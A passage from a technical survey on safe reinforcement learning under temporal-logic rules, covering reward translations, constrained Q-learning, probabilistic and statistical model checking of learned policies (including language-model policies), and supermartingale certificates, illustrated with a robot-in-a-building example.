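Suppose the penalty is −1, γ = 0.9, the red door is safe with probability 0.01, and the blue room causes a violation with probability 0.001 per step. The red door then has a value of −9.9 and the blue door about −0.09. The red door has the higher value only if γ exceeds about 0.99999. Many people would choose the blue door anyway, since it gives the robot about 1,000 safe steps on average. The theorem shows only that a discounted reward cannot reliably minimise the probability of *ever* breaking the rule.

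Several methods avoid the problem by requiring a discount factor, or a similar parameter, close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues point out that the value needed depends on the transition probabilities here too, so in practice users pick a large value and hope it is large enough.

### Average rewards instead of discounted ones

The same paper gives a translation that does preserve optimality for safety. The robot receives 1 for every safe step and 0 for every step after a violation, and the objective is the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. A run that never breaks the rule averages 1, while a run that breaks it averages 0 in the long run, however late the violation happens. The expected average therefore equals the probability of staying safe. In the locked dirty room, "rush" is worth 0.5 and "slide" is worth 0.

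Alur and colleagues formulate this with a reward machine, a finite automaton that also outputs a reward at each step. For any regular safety rule, the safety automaton can serve as the reward machine. They left open whether all LTL rules can be translated into reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that they can, along with every other rule that an automaton on infinite traces can express.

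The memory in the reward machine is essential. For example, a car may be required to visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, the reward for driving past the station is the same before and after the visit. A car that visits once and a car that never visits then have the same long-run average reward, although only the first satisfies the rule.

Average rewards are harder to learn from. Small errors in the estimated probabilities have little effect on a discounted return, but they can greatly change the probability of staying safe forever. A tiny chance of a violation at each step can change the risk from 0 to 1, as with the robot that waits in the hall. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that, for safety rules, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of mistakes that is bounded in advance regardless of the transition probabilities.

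The proof compares two environments. In one, staying put is perfectly safe and leaving carries a small risk δ at each later step. In the other, the risks are reversed. No policy is close to optimal in both, and a learner can tell the environments apart only by observing the rare event, which it can easily miss in a limited number of trials.

Learning in the limit is still possible. The 2024 paper solves a sequence of discounted problems with increasing accuracy and proves that the resulting policies approach the optimal long-run average. The proof needs no special assumptions about the structure of the environment. This matters for safety because many earlier proofs exclude cases with more than one region that a run may never leave, and a product with a rejecting sink has at least two, the safe region and the sink. However, the method gives no way to determine when the learner is close enough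 to the optimum to stop.

### Discounting only at accepting states

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and apply the discount only after such visits. Time spent in other states therefore does not reduce the value of later rewards.

In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a state that is accepting at every step, and otherwise to a sink. With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9, A is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 and B is worth 10α, so the agent prefers B when α = 0.6, even though A is certain to satisfy the specification. With eventual discounting, the gaps between visits no longer matter, so A is worth 10 and B is still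 worth 6.

This change makes no difference for a pure safety rule, because every safe state is accepting and so the discount applies at every step until the violation. In the locked dirty room with γ = 0.9, "rush" is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and "slide" is worth (1 − 0.9¹⁰) × 10 ≈ 6.5, so the robot still slides.

The guarantee that Voloshin and colleagues prove reflects this. The probability of satisfaction falls short of the best possible one by at most

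2 · log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that end up violating the specification. A robot that slides makes about ten such visits before the violation. For γ = 0.9 the bound is then about 2.1, which is no information about a probability. For the blue room, O is about 1,000, so γ must be much closer to 1 before the bound becomes useful.

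The method does work if the robot's task has an end. In the building, every run finishes in the kitchen, so the designer can make a state accepting only when the robot is in the kitchen and has not broken the rule. A violating run then makes no accepting visits, so O is 0 and the return is exactly 10 times the probability of staying safe. "Rush" is now worth 5 and "slide" is worth 0. This relies on the robot reaching the kitchen with probability 1 and staying there. A robot that works indefinitely has no such final state to reward.

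Like Sadigh and colleagues, Voloshin and colleagues reuse each observation for every automaton state. The robot can therefore use a run in which it was clean to learn that "short" is dangerous when it is unwashed. Copying values from an ancestor state, as in progressive safeguarded learning, would have taught it the opposite. In Voloshin and colleagues' experiments, reusing observations sped up learning in every environment except a simulated car.

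### Safety as a separate constraint

In the parcel example, the robot breaks the rule because the task reward and the penalty are combined in a single number. A constrained MDP keeps them separate. The robot maximises the expected task reward J_r subject to J_c < L, where J_c is the expected cost of violations and L is a limit. A policy that is certain to break the rule is then unacceptable, however much the parcel is worth.

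J_c is usually a discounted sum, so late violations again count for little. Suppose a violation incurs a cost of 1 when it happens, γ = 0.9 and L = 0.1. A policy that is certain to break the rule at step 22 then has J_c = 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, which satisfies the constraint.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, replace the sum with a minimum. Their program finds the automaton's dead states and derives a safety condition from the transitions that lead into them. A function c is positive while this condition holds and negative when it fails. The constraint is

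E[minₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] > L,

with L = 0 by default. One violation makes the minimum negative, whether it happens at step 0 or at step 1,000.

The program learns this minimum with a second set of Q-values, Q_c, whose target after each step is

γ_c · min{c, Q_c(next)} + (1 − γ_c) · c.

The factor γ_c rises towards 1 during training, so late violations eventually count in full. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest task value among those whose Q_c exceeds L. The agent learns the task itself through hindsight experience replay, which treats the place a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal.

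The experiments tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant", with five million training steps and five random seeds per task. One of the two rival methods gives a penalty of −1,000 for every unsafe step, and the other ends the run at a violation. The table shows the percentage of test runs that satisfied the whole specification.

| Robot | Task | Minimum-safety constraint | Penalty of −1,000 | Ending the run |
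|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | two goals in order | 83.8 | 98.8 | 0 |
| Quadcopter | two goals in order | 100 | 98.8 | 0 |
| Ant | two goals in order | 98.8 | 91.2 | 1.2 |
| Point mass | one goal, avoid a region | 100 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Quadcopter | one goal, avoid a region | 95 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Ant | one goal, avoid a region | 85 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

The method with the large penalty did well on tasks with nothing to avoid but failed almost completely on tasks with a forbidden region. Such a large penalty should make the safe route optimal in these simple tasks, so the method probably failed because the penalty is hard to learn from, not because of the faulty incentives in the counterexamples. The table doesn't separate collisions from missed goals, so it can't distinguish an agent that became too cautious to reach the goal from one that drove through the forbidden region.

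Part of the advantage comes from hindsight replay, which the rival methods lacked. Without it, the new method's success rate over all tasks except an endless loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. To isolate the effect of the constraint, Manganaris and colleagues replaced the minimum with the usual discounted sum of costs. With the best of four limits on that sum, success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm with three goals and two obstacles, which succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and then ran it on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

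When outcomes are random, a policy can meet the default limit of L = 0 and still violate the condition often. If c is 1 for safe steps and −1 for violations, the expected minimum is 1 − 2 × risk, so L = 0 allows any risk below 0.5. A risk below 0.01 would require L = 0.98. The paper's own c measures how far the agent is from violating the condition, so the expected minimum no longer determines the risk. If 80% of runs enter the forbidden region slightly, with a minimum of −0.1, and the rest stay well clear of it, with a minimum of 1, the expected minimum is 0.12 and the policy meets the limit.

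They write that the final policy will, if possible, never incur a cost. This is true if the outcome of every action is certain, but it can be false in the robot's original building. In the dirty room, "rush" has a risk of 0.2 and an expected minimum of 0.6, so the default limit allows it. If the task reward favours speed strongly enough, the robot will rush, even though going back to wash has no risk.

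## Checking a learned policy when the environment model is known

A trained policy can earn a high reward and still break its rule, as the robot does when it slides down the chute to collect a parcel. The reward does not show how safe the policy is. Given a model of the environment, a program can compute the policy's risk without running the robot.

### From a frozen policy to linear equations

A fixed policy turns the product into a Markov chain, and the check has five steps:

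1. Freeze the policy so that it no longer changes.
2. Start from the initial pair, look up the policy's action there, and add every pair to which that action can lead. Repeat this for each new pair until no more appear.
3. Assign a risk of 1 to each violated pair, and a risk of 0 to each pair from which no path leads to a violated pair.
4. Solve the equations x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′) for all the remaining pairs s together.
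5. Compare the risk of the initial pair with the required limit.

The equations are linear because the policy fixes every choice of action. Finding the lowest risk any policy can achieve requires a minimum over actions in each equation. Skipping step 3 would leave some risks undetermined. The equation for (kitchen, q0), for example, is x = x, which every number solves.

For rules that include goals, step 3 needs different targets. Shao and Kwiatkowska use the chain's rejecting sink components in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*. Their definition requires that no transition leave the component, a condition missing from the two printed definitions of automaton sinks.

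They used the model checker PRISM to compute the exact probability that their learned policies satisfied the specification. They write that earlier papers had judged such policies indirectly, by their value functions or rewards. The exact check also exposed bad training parameters. In one small environment, learning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 did not converge to the policy most likely to satisfy the specification.

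### Three policies for the robot

The robot's building is small enough that the check can be done by hand. The policies in the first three rows of this table all begin with "short", and the one in the last row never does.

| In the hall, clean | In the dirty room | In the hall, unwashed | Reachable pairs | Risk | Average steps to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | back | short | 5 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
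| short | rush | never there | 5 | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| short | back | long | 5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| long | never there | never there | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The first row shows the policy whose equation, x = 0.9 + 0.1x, already gave a risk of 0.1. With "rush", the risk is 0.2 in the dirty room and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from the start. The policy that washes after going back needs no equations, because step 2 never reaches a violated pair.

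A limit of 0.05 rules out only the policy with a risk of 0.1. A limit of 0.01 also rules out "rush".

### Deploying the policy without its memory

The policy that takes "short" when clean and "long" when unwashed needs the automaton state as an input. If an engineer installs it on a robot whose software never updates that input from q0, the robot takes "short" every time it is in the hall. If the robot still goes back from the dirty room, it behaves exactly like the policy in the table's first row, and its risk is 0.1 instead of 0.

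Even the choice of "back" is uncertain. The pair (dirty room, q0) cannot occur in the product, so nobody trained or checked the policy there. A lookup table would have no entry for it, and a neural network would return an unchecked action.

Losing the automaton's state just once is nearly as harmful. If the software restarts when the robot first returns to the hall unwashed, and resets the automaton to q0, the robot takes "short" and enters the kitchen with probability 0.9. Otherwise it enters the dirty room again, the automaton moves to q1, and the robot goes back and washes. The risk from the start is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

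To find such faults, the program has to track both the true automaton state, which it uses to judge the run, and the state the policy receives, which the policy uses to choose the action. If the program gives the policy the true state instead, it computes a risk of 0 for a robot that breaks the rule in one run out of ten.

### Reading a counterexample

When an ordinary program fails a check, the model checker can return one run that breaks the rule. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this a counterexample trace in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. When the rule limits the probability of a violation, one run may not be enough to show that the limit is exceeded, and the counterexample is then a set of violating runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

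Under the policy with "short" and "back", the most likely violation is the run hall, dirty room, hall, kitchen, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This run is enough to show that the policy exceeds a risk limit of 0.05. Showing that it exceeds a limit of 0.095 also requires the run with two visits to the dirty room, which has probability 0.009. If the risk must be strictly below 0.1, the policy fails because its total risk is exactly 0.1, but no finite set of runs can prove this because their probabilities always sum to less than 0.1.

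The violation comes at the end of the run, but the mistake may come earlier. One can find it by noting the minimum risk of each pair along the run. In the run above, the minimum risk is 0 until the robot takes "short" in (hall, q1), and then jumps to 1, so that is the action to change. If the robot had instead taken "slide" in the dirty room, the minimum risk would have jumped when the robot entered the chute, one step before the violation.

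Rieder and colleagues use a similar idea in their "execution trees". A tree begins with the action in question and then follows only the safest available actions, so that later mistakes by the policy do not add to the result. In one example, an agent at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. If the agent keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there it hits the object within two steps even if it brakes. For the robot, the tree for "short" in (hall, q1) has two branches. One has probability 0.9 and ends in (kitchen, q2), and the other has probability 0.1 and leaves the robot still able to wash.

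### The random and the greedy version of a policy

Many learning methods produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action. During training the agent samples from these probabilities, but engineers often deploy the greedy version, which always takes the most likely action. The two versions are different policies, and either can be safer.

Suppose that in (hall, q1) the robot's policy gives "long" a probability of 0.9, "short" 0.08 and "slide" 0.02, and that it otherwise takes "short" when clean and "back" in the dirty room. The greedy version always washes and has no risk, while the random version has a risk of about 0.0093. If the policy instead gives "short" 0.51 and "long" 0.49, the greedy version never washes and has a risk of 0.1, while the random version washes about half the time and has a risk of about 0.048.

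The program should therefore check the version that will run. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) give a method for the random version and compare it with a baseline they call "deterministic safety estimates". Checking the random version can take more computation. If every action has a positive probability, as is usual for neural networks with random outputs, step 2 must follow all of them. The robot's chain then contains all eight pairs of the product instead of five.

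### Querying a neural network state by state

Step 2 of the check needs only the policy's action in each reachable pair, so it works for a neural network of any size or design. Gross, Jansen and colleagues built a tool on this principle in *COOL-MC* (2022). It works with the model checker Storm, which queries the network while building the chain. The tool can therefore check a policy even when the full MDP is too large to build, as Gross points out for a model of hospital treatment in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026).

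COOL-MC handles memoryless policies. To check a rule about the past, the designer has to make the automaton state one of the model's variables, so that the network receives it as an input.

A network may also select an action that is not available. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order, so its result applies to the network combined with this rule. Suppose the robot's network selects "long" in the dirty room, where only "back", "rush" and "slide" are available. COOL-MC substitutes "back", and if the network otherwise acts correctly, the computed risk is 0. If the robot's own software instead substitutes the last available action, "slide", the real risk is 0.1.

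### Language models that choose the actions

The same procedure works when the policy is a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) convert each reachable state into a prompt describing the task and the current situation. The model answers with the name of an action, a parser reads the answer, and the program adds the states that action can lead to. They fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer.

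The experiments tested five small open models, run on an ordinary computer, on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent on a slippery frozen lake must not fall into a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the computed probability of each failure for these models and, for comparison, for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Stock market |
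|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The chains were small, with 4 to 691 states for the language models, and getting the models' answers took most of the time. The largest chain took 678 seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed 15,276 seconds for a lake with 17 states. Checking the trained network took at most 5 seconds per task.

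Two of the zeros in the table mean less than they seem to. Mistral's chain on the lake has only 4 states and 10 transitions. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 4 × 4 grid, and only a policy that tries to go up at every step produces a chain of this size with no risk. Under that policy, the agent slides back and forth along the top row and never reaches the goal. In the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers in a chain of 6 states, so its result depends partly on the parser's default action.

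These models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the probabilities are weak evidence of what language models can do now. The speed problem remains for any model that needs seconds or minutes per answer. A verdict also requires the model to answer identical prompts identically, which cloud services do not guarantee even when the program always asks for the most likely next word.

### Networks written by a language model

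Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, avoids both problems by using the language model only at design time. The model reads a description of the task and writes all the weights of a small neural network, without training. The finished network is fast and always gives the same answer for the same input. Storm then checks the network. If it fails, the language model receives the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated run, and edits the weights.

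Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote networks for the frozen lake, the stock market and a taxi with two jobs. The environments had between 17 and 14,551 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the highest possible probability of success, which is 0.822 on the lake and 1 in the other two tasks.

Gross then added a safety rule that, until the taxi has completed both jobs, it must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that satisfied this requirement with probability 1. In one run, the first network already did so, but it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then revised the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of satisfying the requirement from 1 to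 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1.

The share of good actions is a poor measure of a policy's safety. Wrong actions in states the policy never reaches do no harm, but one wrong action in a state that every run passes through is enough to make the policy unsafe.

The formula uses "until" in the strong sense, so the probability of 0 doesn't distinguish between a taxi running low on fuel with a passenger on board and a taxi never finishing its jobs. Checking the fuel condition alone, as a pure safety rule, would separate the two.

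### Continuous states and cells

A program cannot list all reachable pairs if the state includes real numbers, such as a position or a speed. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) describes two alternatives, one of which is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and check a finite model whose states are the cells.

The finite model gives a reliable upper bound on the risk only if it allows for every point in a cell. For each cell, the program finds every action the network might choose there and every cell those actions might lead to, then assumes the worst case. Suppose the dirty room is one cell, and the network chooses "back" in its left half and "rush" in its right half. If each choice has the same consequences as before, the cell gets a risk of 0.2. Splitting the cell in two gives a risk of 0 for the left half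 and 0.2 for the right.

The true risk can never exceed such a bound, but the bound can be much too high if the cells are large. Small cells require more computation. With 100 divisions per dimension, a four-dimensional system has 100 million cells, and the number of states in the product is that figure multiplied by the number of automaton states.

### Certificates instead of enumeration

The other way is to find a formula that proves the bound for all states at once. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, state a rule of this kind for the probability of leaving a region. Applied to the product, it requires a function V with three properties:

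- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every violated pair.
- In every other pair, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

The risk from any pair is then at most the value of V at that pair. V is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value never rises. If V starts at 0.03, its expected value can never exceed 0.03, so at most 3% of runs can reach a pair where V is 1 or more.

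For the robot that takes "short" and then "rush", let V be 0.03 in (hall, q0), 0.3 in (dirty room, q1), 1 in (kitchen, q2) and 0 elsewhere. In the hall, the expected next value is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which equals V there. In the dirty room, it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is below 0.3. So V proves that the risk is at most 0.03. The true risk is 0.02, and the true risks form the tightest certificate. Anyone can check the bound from V one pair at a time, without solving equations.

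In a finite product, solving the equations is simpler than using a certificate, but a certificate can cover infinitely many states with one formula. In an example from the 2024 paper by Abate and colleagues, a number x starts at 100, and each step halves it and adds noise between −0.1 and 0.1. It must not fall below −1 before it settles between −1 and 1. If x is at least −0.2, the next value is at least 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.1 = −0.2. Therefore x never falls below −0.2, and the automaton never enters its rejecting state. The paper's method covers only rules that hold with probability 1.

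Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, also handle rules that may fail with some probability. They form the product with an automaton and treat as unsafe every automaton state from which no accepting state is reachable. Their safety certificate must start at or below a negative number η, be at least 0 in unsafe states, and fall by at least ε on average in each step while it is at or below 0. If its change per step stays within an interval of length M, the probability of staying safe is at least

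1 − exp(8 · ε · η / M²).

In the paper's example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3, moves by a random amount between −2 and 1, and gets stuck if it passes 100. The certificate −9 + (5/16)x has η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, which gives a bound of 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995. The paper's program automatically found certificates for a bound of 0.9999 in 0.35 to 172 seconds, depending on the rule, and took 28.6 seconds for "never pass 100". All these tests used a one-dimensional walk. The program also requires a polynomial controller, so it does not cover ordinary neural policies.

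The certificate can be a neural network. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) reports that such certificates give tighter upper bounds than linear ones. They also don't require first computing a region that contains all the reachable states.

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with suitable rewards the value function yields a certificate if the policy satisfies the rule with probability 1 and meets some further conditions. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with eight rules and two policies per rule. The certificates were valid for all eight policies that satisfied their rule and invalid for the eight that did not, and they confirmed these verdicts with PRISM. But they computed the value functions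 exactly from the known model, and wrote that no method yet learns such certificates from data for the full range of automaton rules.

The choice of reward matters because the discounted penalty from the previous section does not give a valid upper bound on the probability of breaking the rule. An unwashed robot in the hall that takes "slide" is certain to break the rule, but its discounted risk is 0.9² = 0.81. The discounted risk is also not a supermartingale, since it rises to 0.9 in the chute and 1 in the kitchen.

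### When the building differs from the model

All these results apply only to the model. The hospital model that Gross checked, for example, uses probabilities estimated from about 17,000 records of patients with sepsis. One remedy is to give each probability as an interval and compute the worst case. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that Storm supports such interval MDPs.

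Suppose "short" leads to the dirty room with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and "rush" leads to the kitchen with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The risk of taking "short" and then "rush" is then between 0.005 and 0.045. With a limit of 0.03, this policy passes at the original estimates but fails in the worst case. The policy that goes back and washes has no risk anywhere in these intervals, because none of its runs reaches a violated pair.

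Intervals do not help if the real system enters a state that the check never visited. Gross checked six taxi networks written for two jobs on a version with three. All six had completed the two jobs with probability 1. On the three-job version, four still succeeded with probability 1, and two completed the third job with probability 0. The errors of those two were in states after the second job, where the original task had already ended.

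The robot that always takes "long" has the same weakness, since its check covers only the hall, the wash station and the kitchen. If the robot takes a wrong turn into the dirty room one time in a thousand, its risk depends on the action its policy chooses there, which the check did not examine. If that action is "slide", the risk is 0.001 instead of 0. To cover this case, the designer can add the wrong turn to the model as a possible outcome, or start the check from every pair in the product.

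## Checking a learned policy from sampled runs

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a tester can't calculate the probability that the frozen policy breaks the rule, but can estimate it by running the policy many times and counting the violations. This approach, called statistical model checking, requires the automaton, the labels and a way to restart the robot, but no model of the building.

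### Counting violations

The tester first fixes the number of runs n and the number of steps H per run. During each run, a program tracks the automaton state and records a violation if the automaton reaches a rejecting sink.

If the policy breaks the rule within H steps with probability p, the probability that none of the n runs contains a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bound the risk by p at 95% confidence, the tester needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs without a violation, which makes this probability at most 0.05.

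| Upper bound on the risk | Runs needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs give an upper bound of about 3/n on the risk. The 95% is a property of the test, meaning that a policy with a risk of 1% or more passes at most 5% of the time. The robot that takes "short" and then "rush" has a risk of 0.02 and would pass the 299-run test about once in 420 attempts. The runs must also be independent. If a simulator starts every run from the same random seed, all 299 runs will be identical.

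To tolerate one violation, the tester needs 473 runs for the 1% bound and must choose that number in advance. Suppose the tester instead plans 299 runs and adds 174 more if exactly one contains a violation. A policy with a risk of exactly 1% then has a second chance to pass, and its overall probability of passing is 7.6%.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the same mistake in the correctness proofs of six earlier methods. Each method gathers samples and recomputes a confidence interval until the interval is narrow enough, but uses the full error allowance for every interval. With the standard intervals, a tester who keeps recomputing can be certain to eventually get one that excludes the true value. The practical damage seems limited so far, because Kueffner and colleagues could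 not find a case where the existing programs, which use very wide intervals, fail reliably.

One remedy is to divide the allowed error probability between looks, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second and so on. The first look then needs 368 clean runs to bound the probability of an unsafe run at 1%. A confidence sequence is more efficient. With the stated confidence, all its intervals are correct at once, so the tester can stop at any time. In the experiments of Kueffner and colleagues, a program built on confidence sequences needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

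### What a fixed horizon leaves open

The bound covers only the H steps of the test. Suppose a robot breaks its rule with probability 0.0001 at each step. Over 100 steps its risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, so it has roughly a 5% chance of passing 299 test runs of that length. Over 100,000 steps its risk is 99.995%.

If the risk is the same at every step, the tester can extrapolate to longer runs. The test contains 29,900 steps, which is almost enough to bound the risk per step by 0.0001. But that bound still allows a violation to be nearly certain over 100,000 steps. More testing can lower the bound, but it can't show that the risk is zero. After a million clean steps, the risk per step might still be 10⁻⁸. A robot with that risk completes a million steps without a violation 99% of the time, so any test of that length that passes a perfectly safe robot with probability 0.95 passes this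 one with probability at least 0.94. Yet this robot is certain to break its rule if it runs forever. The same argument applies to a test of any finite length if the risk per step is small enough.

A violation within H steps is also a violation of the infinite run, so short runs give a lower bound on the risk that remains valid for longer ones.

An upper bound for the infinite run requires further knowledge. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) list what earlier methods assume, such as the full graph of possible transitions, and show that it is enough to know a lower bound p_min on all nonzero transition probabilities. Their program checks whether a run seems to have settled in a set of states. If p_min is 0.01 and a state in the set has an exit, the probability that the run visits that state 500 times without taking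 the exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

In every run, the robot ends up in the kitchen and stays there. A tester who knows the floor plan can end a run as soon as the robot arrives. Otherwise, the tester has to let the run continue for about 500 steps in the kitchen before concluding, at 99% confidence, that the robot will stay.

### Why no learner can promise a safe policy

The same difficulty is behind the proof by Alur and colleagues that no learner can bound its number of mistakes in advance for safety rules. They rule out a guarantee called "PAC-MDP" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which applies to algorithms that output a new policy after every step or reset. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − p, at most N of all the policies the algorithm ever outputs have a probability of safety more than ε below the best achievable. N may depend on p, ε,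 the size of the rule and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

Of the two environments in the proof, call the one where only leaving is risky world A and the one where only staying put is risky world B. The contradiction comes from counting policies:

1. A nearly optimal policy for world A stays put forever with probability at least 1 − ε, so in world B it breaks the rule with at least that probability. For ε below ½, no policy therefore suits both worlds.
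2. Suppose an algorithm has the guarantee with p = 0.1. Take its first K = 2N + 1 policies, and choose the risk per step, δ, so small that (1 − δ)ᴷ is at least 0.9.
3. In either world, with probability at least 0.8, the algorithm sees no violation in its first K steps and most of its first K policies are nearly optimal for that world.
4. As long as no violation occurs, both worlds produce the same observations as a world C without any risk. In world C, most of the K policies would therefore suit world A with probability at least 0.8, and most would suit world B with probability at least 0.8. These two events exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

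Even an allowance of a million bad policies does not help, because δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is then small enough for the argument.

Alur and colleagues also report that an algorithm with the guarantee exists for an LTL formula exactly when the first N steps of a trace, for some fixed N, always determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved the same result at the same time. The robot's actual rule does not meet this condition, although it would if it were limited to "Do not enter the kitchen unwashed during the first 100 steps".

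### Certifying a given policy

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples alone can yield a proof that a given policy satisfies almost-sure reachability, meaning that it reaches a target with probability 1.

The proof is a function V, called a ranking supermartingale. V is never negative, and outside the target its expected value falls by at least a fixed positive amount at each step. Because this decrease cannot continue forever, the run reaches the target with probability 1. If the environment is finite and the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, the expected number of remaining steps is such a function, and it falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

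The robot first tries "short". If it lands in the dirty room, it goes back and takes "long". With the kitchen as the target, V is 1.3 in (hall, q0), 3 in (dirty room, q1), 2 in (hall, q1), 1 at the wash station and 0 in the kitchen. In (hall, q0), for instance, the expected next value is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is 1 less than 1.3.

The first result is that no algorithm can learn such a function, or check a proposed one, from a number of samples that depends only on the required confidence and the numbers of states and actions. Akshay and colleagues consider a process that may get stuck in a state and then has only a tiny probability of moving to the target at each step. If it gets stuck half the time and that probability is 0.001, a learner needs at least 2,303 samples to have a 95% chance of observing the target. If the probability is one in a million, it needs about 2.3 million samples.

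The argument about learning wrongly assumes that a learner cannot give a valid V before it has seen the exit. In this example, the learner could guess the values 2 at the start, 1 in the stuck state and 0 at the target, which are valid for every positive exit probability. The argument does hold in a slightly larger example, where the process must pass through two sticky rooms and the learner doesn't know which comes first. V has to be higher in the room further from the target, so no guess is valid for both orders. The argument about checking holds even in the original example, because the values 2, 1, 0 are valid if and only if the exit exists, and a short record may be the same whether or not it does.

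The positive result assumes a known p_min. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, computes the expected number of remaining steps in the estimated model, and uses this function as V for the real environment. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the sum of the errors in all the estimated probabilities. The expected next value of V differs between the estimated model and the real environment by at most Bη, so V remains valid if Bη is below 1. For the robot, B is 3, so a total error below ⅓ is enough.

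To fix the number of samples in advance, the algorithm must work with the worst case. If D is the length of the shortest path to the target from the worst starting state, the sufficient condition is

η < (p_min/2)ᴰ / D.

The robot has p_min = 0.1 and D = 3, which gives about 0.00004 instead of ⅓. The required number of samples grows exponentially with D, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this growth can be avoided.

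Akshay and colleagues experimented on seven small models, the largest with 100 states. The condition Bη < 1 held in four. It failed in the other three, which had rare transitions, most clearly in the largest, where B was 10,667 and Bη about 107. V was nevertheless valid in all seven, and its expected value fell by at least 0.5 at every step. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. But they did not test learning from samples, because they took each model's "learned" probabilities as given and altered them to obtain the "true" ones. All seven policies also reached their targets, so the experiments included no policy that should have been rejected.

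### From reaching a target to avoiding violations

A safety rule requires a run to avoid a set of pairs, so the certificate cannot be applied directly. If the violated pairs were the target, the certificate would prove that the policy is certain to break its rule.

The two kinds of requirement also depend on opposite kinds of evidence. Akshay and colleagues show that, in a finite environment, a policy reaches its target with probability 1 from every state exactly when every state has some path to the target. A tester who knows the set of states can therefore confirm this by observing one such path from each state, and needs p_min only to predict how long that will take. A policy has zero risk when there is no path to a violated pair. The tester may find such a path by sampling runs, but cannot establish that none exists without p_min or the transition graph.

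The certificate proves safety for some tasks that end. If the robot reaches (kitchen, q0) with probability 1, it never breaks its rule, because it can't get there from a violated pair and it never leaves the kitchen afterward. But the tester must already know two facts about missing transitions, namely that the kitchen has no exit and that the list of pairs the policy can reach is complete.

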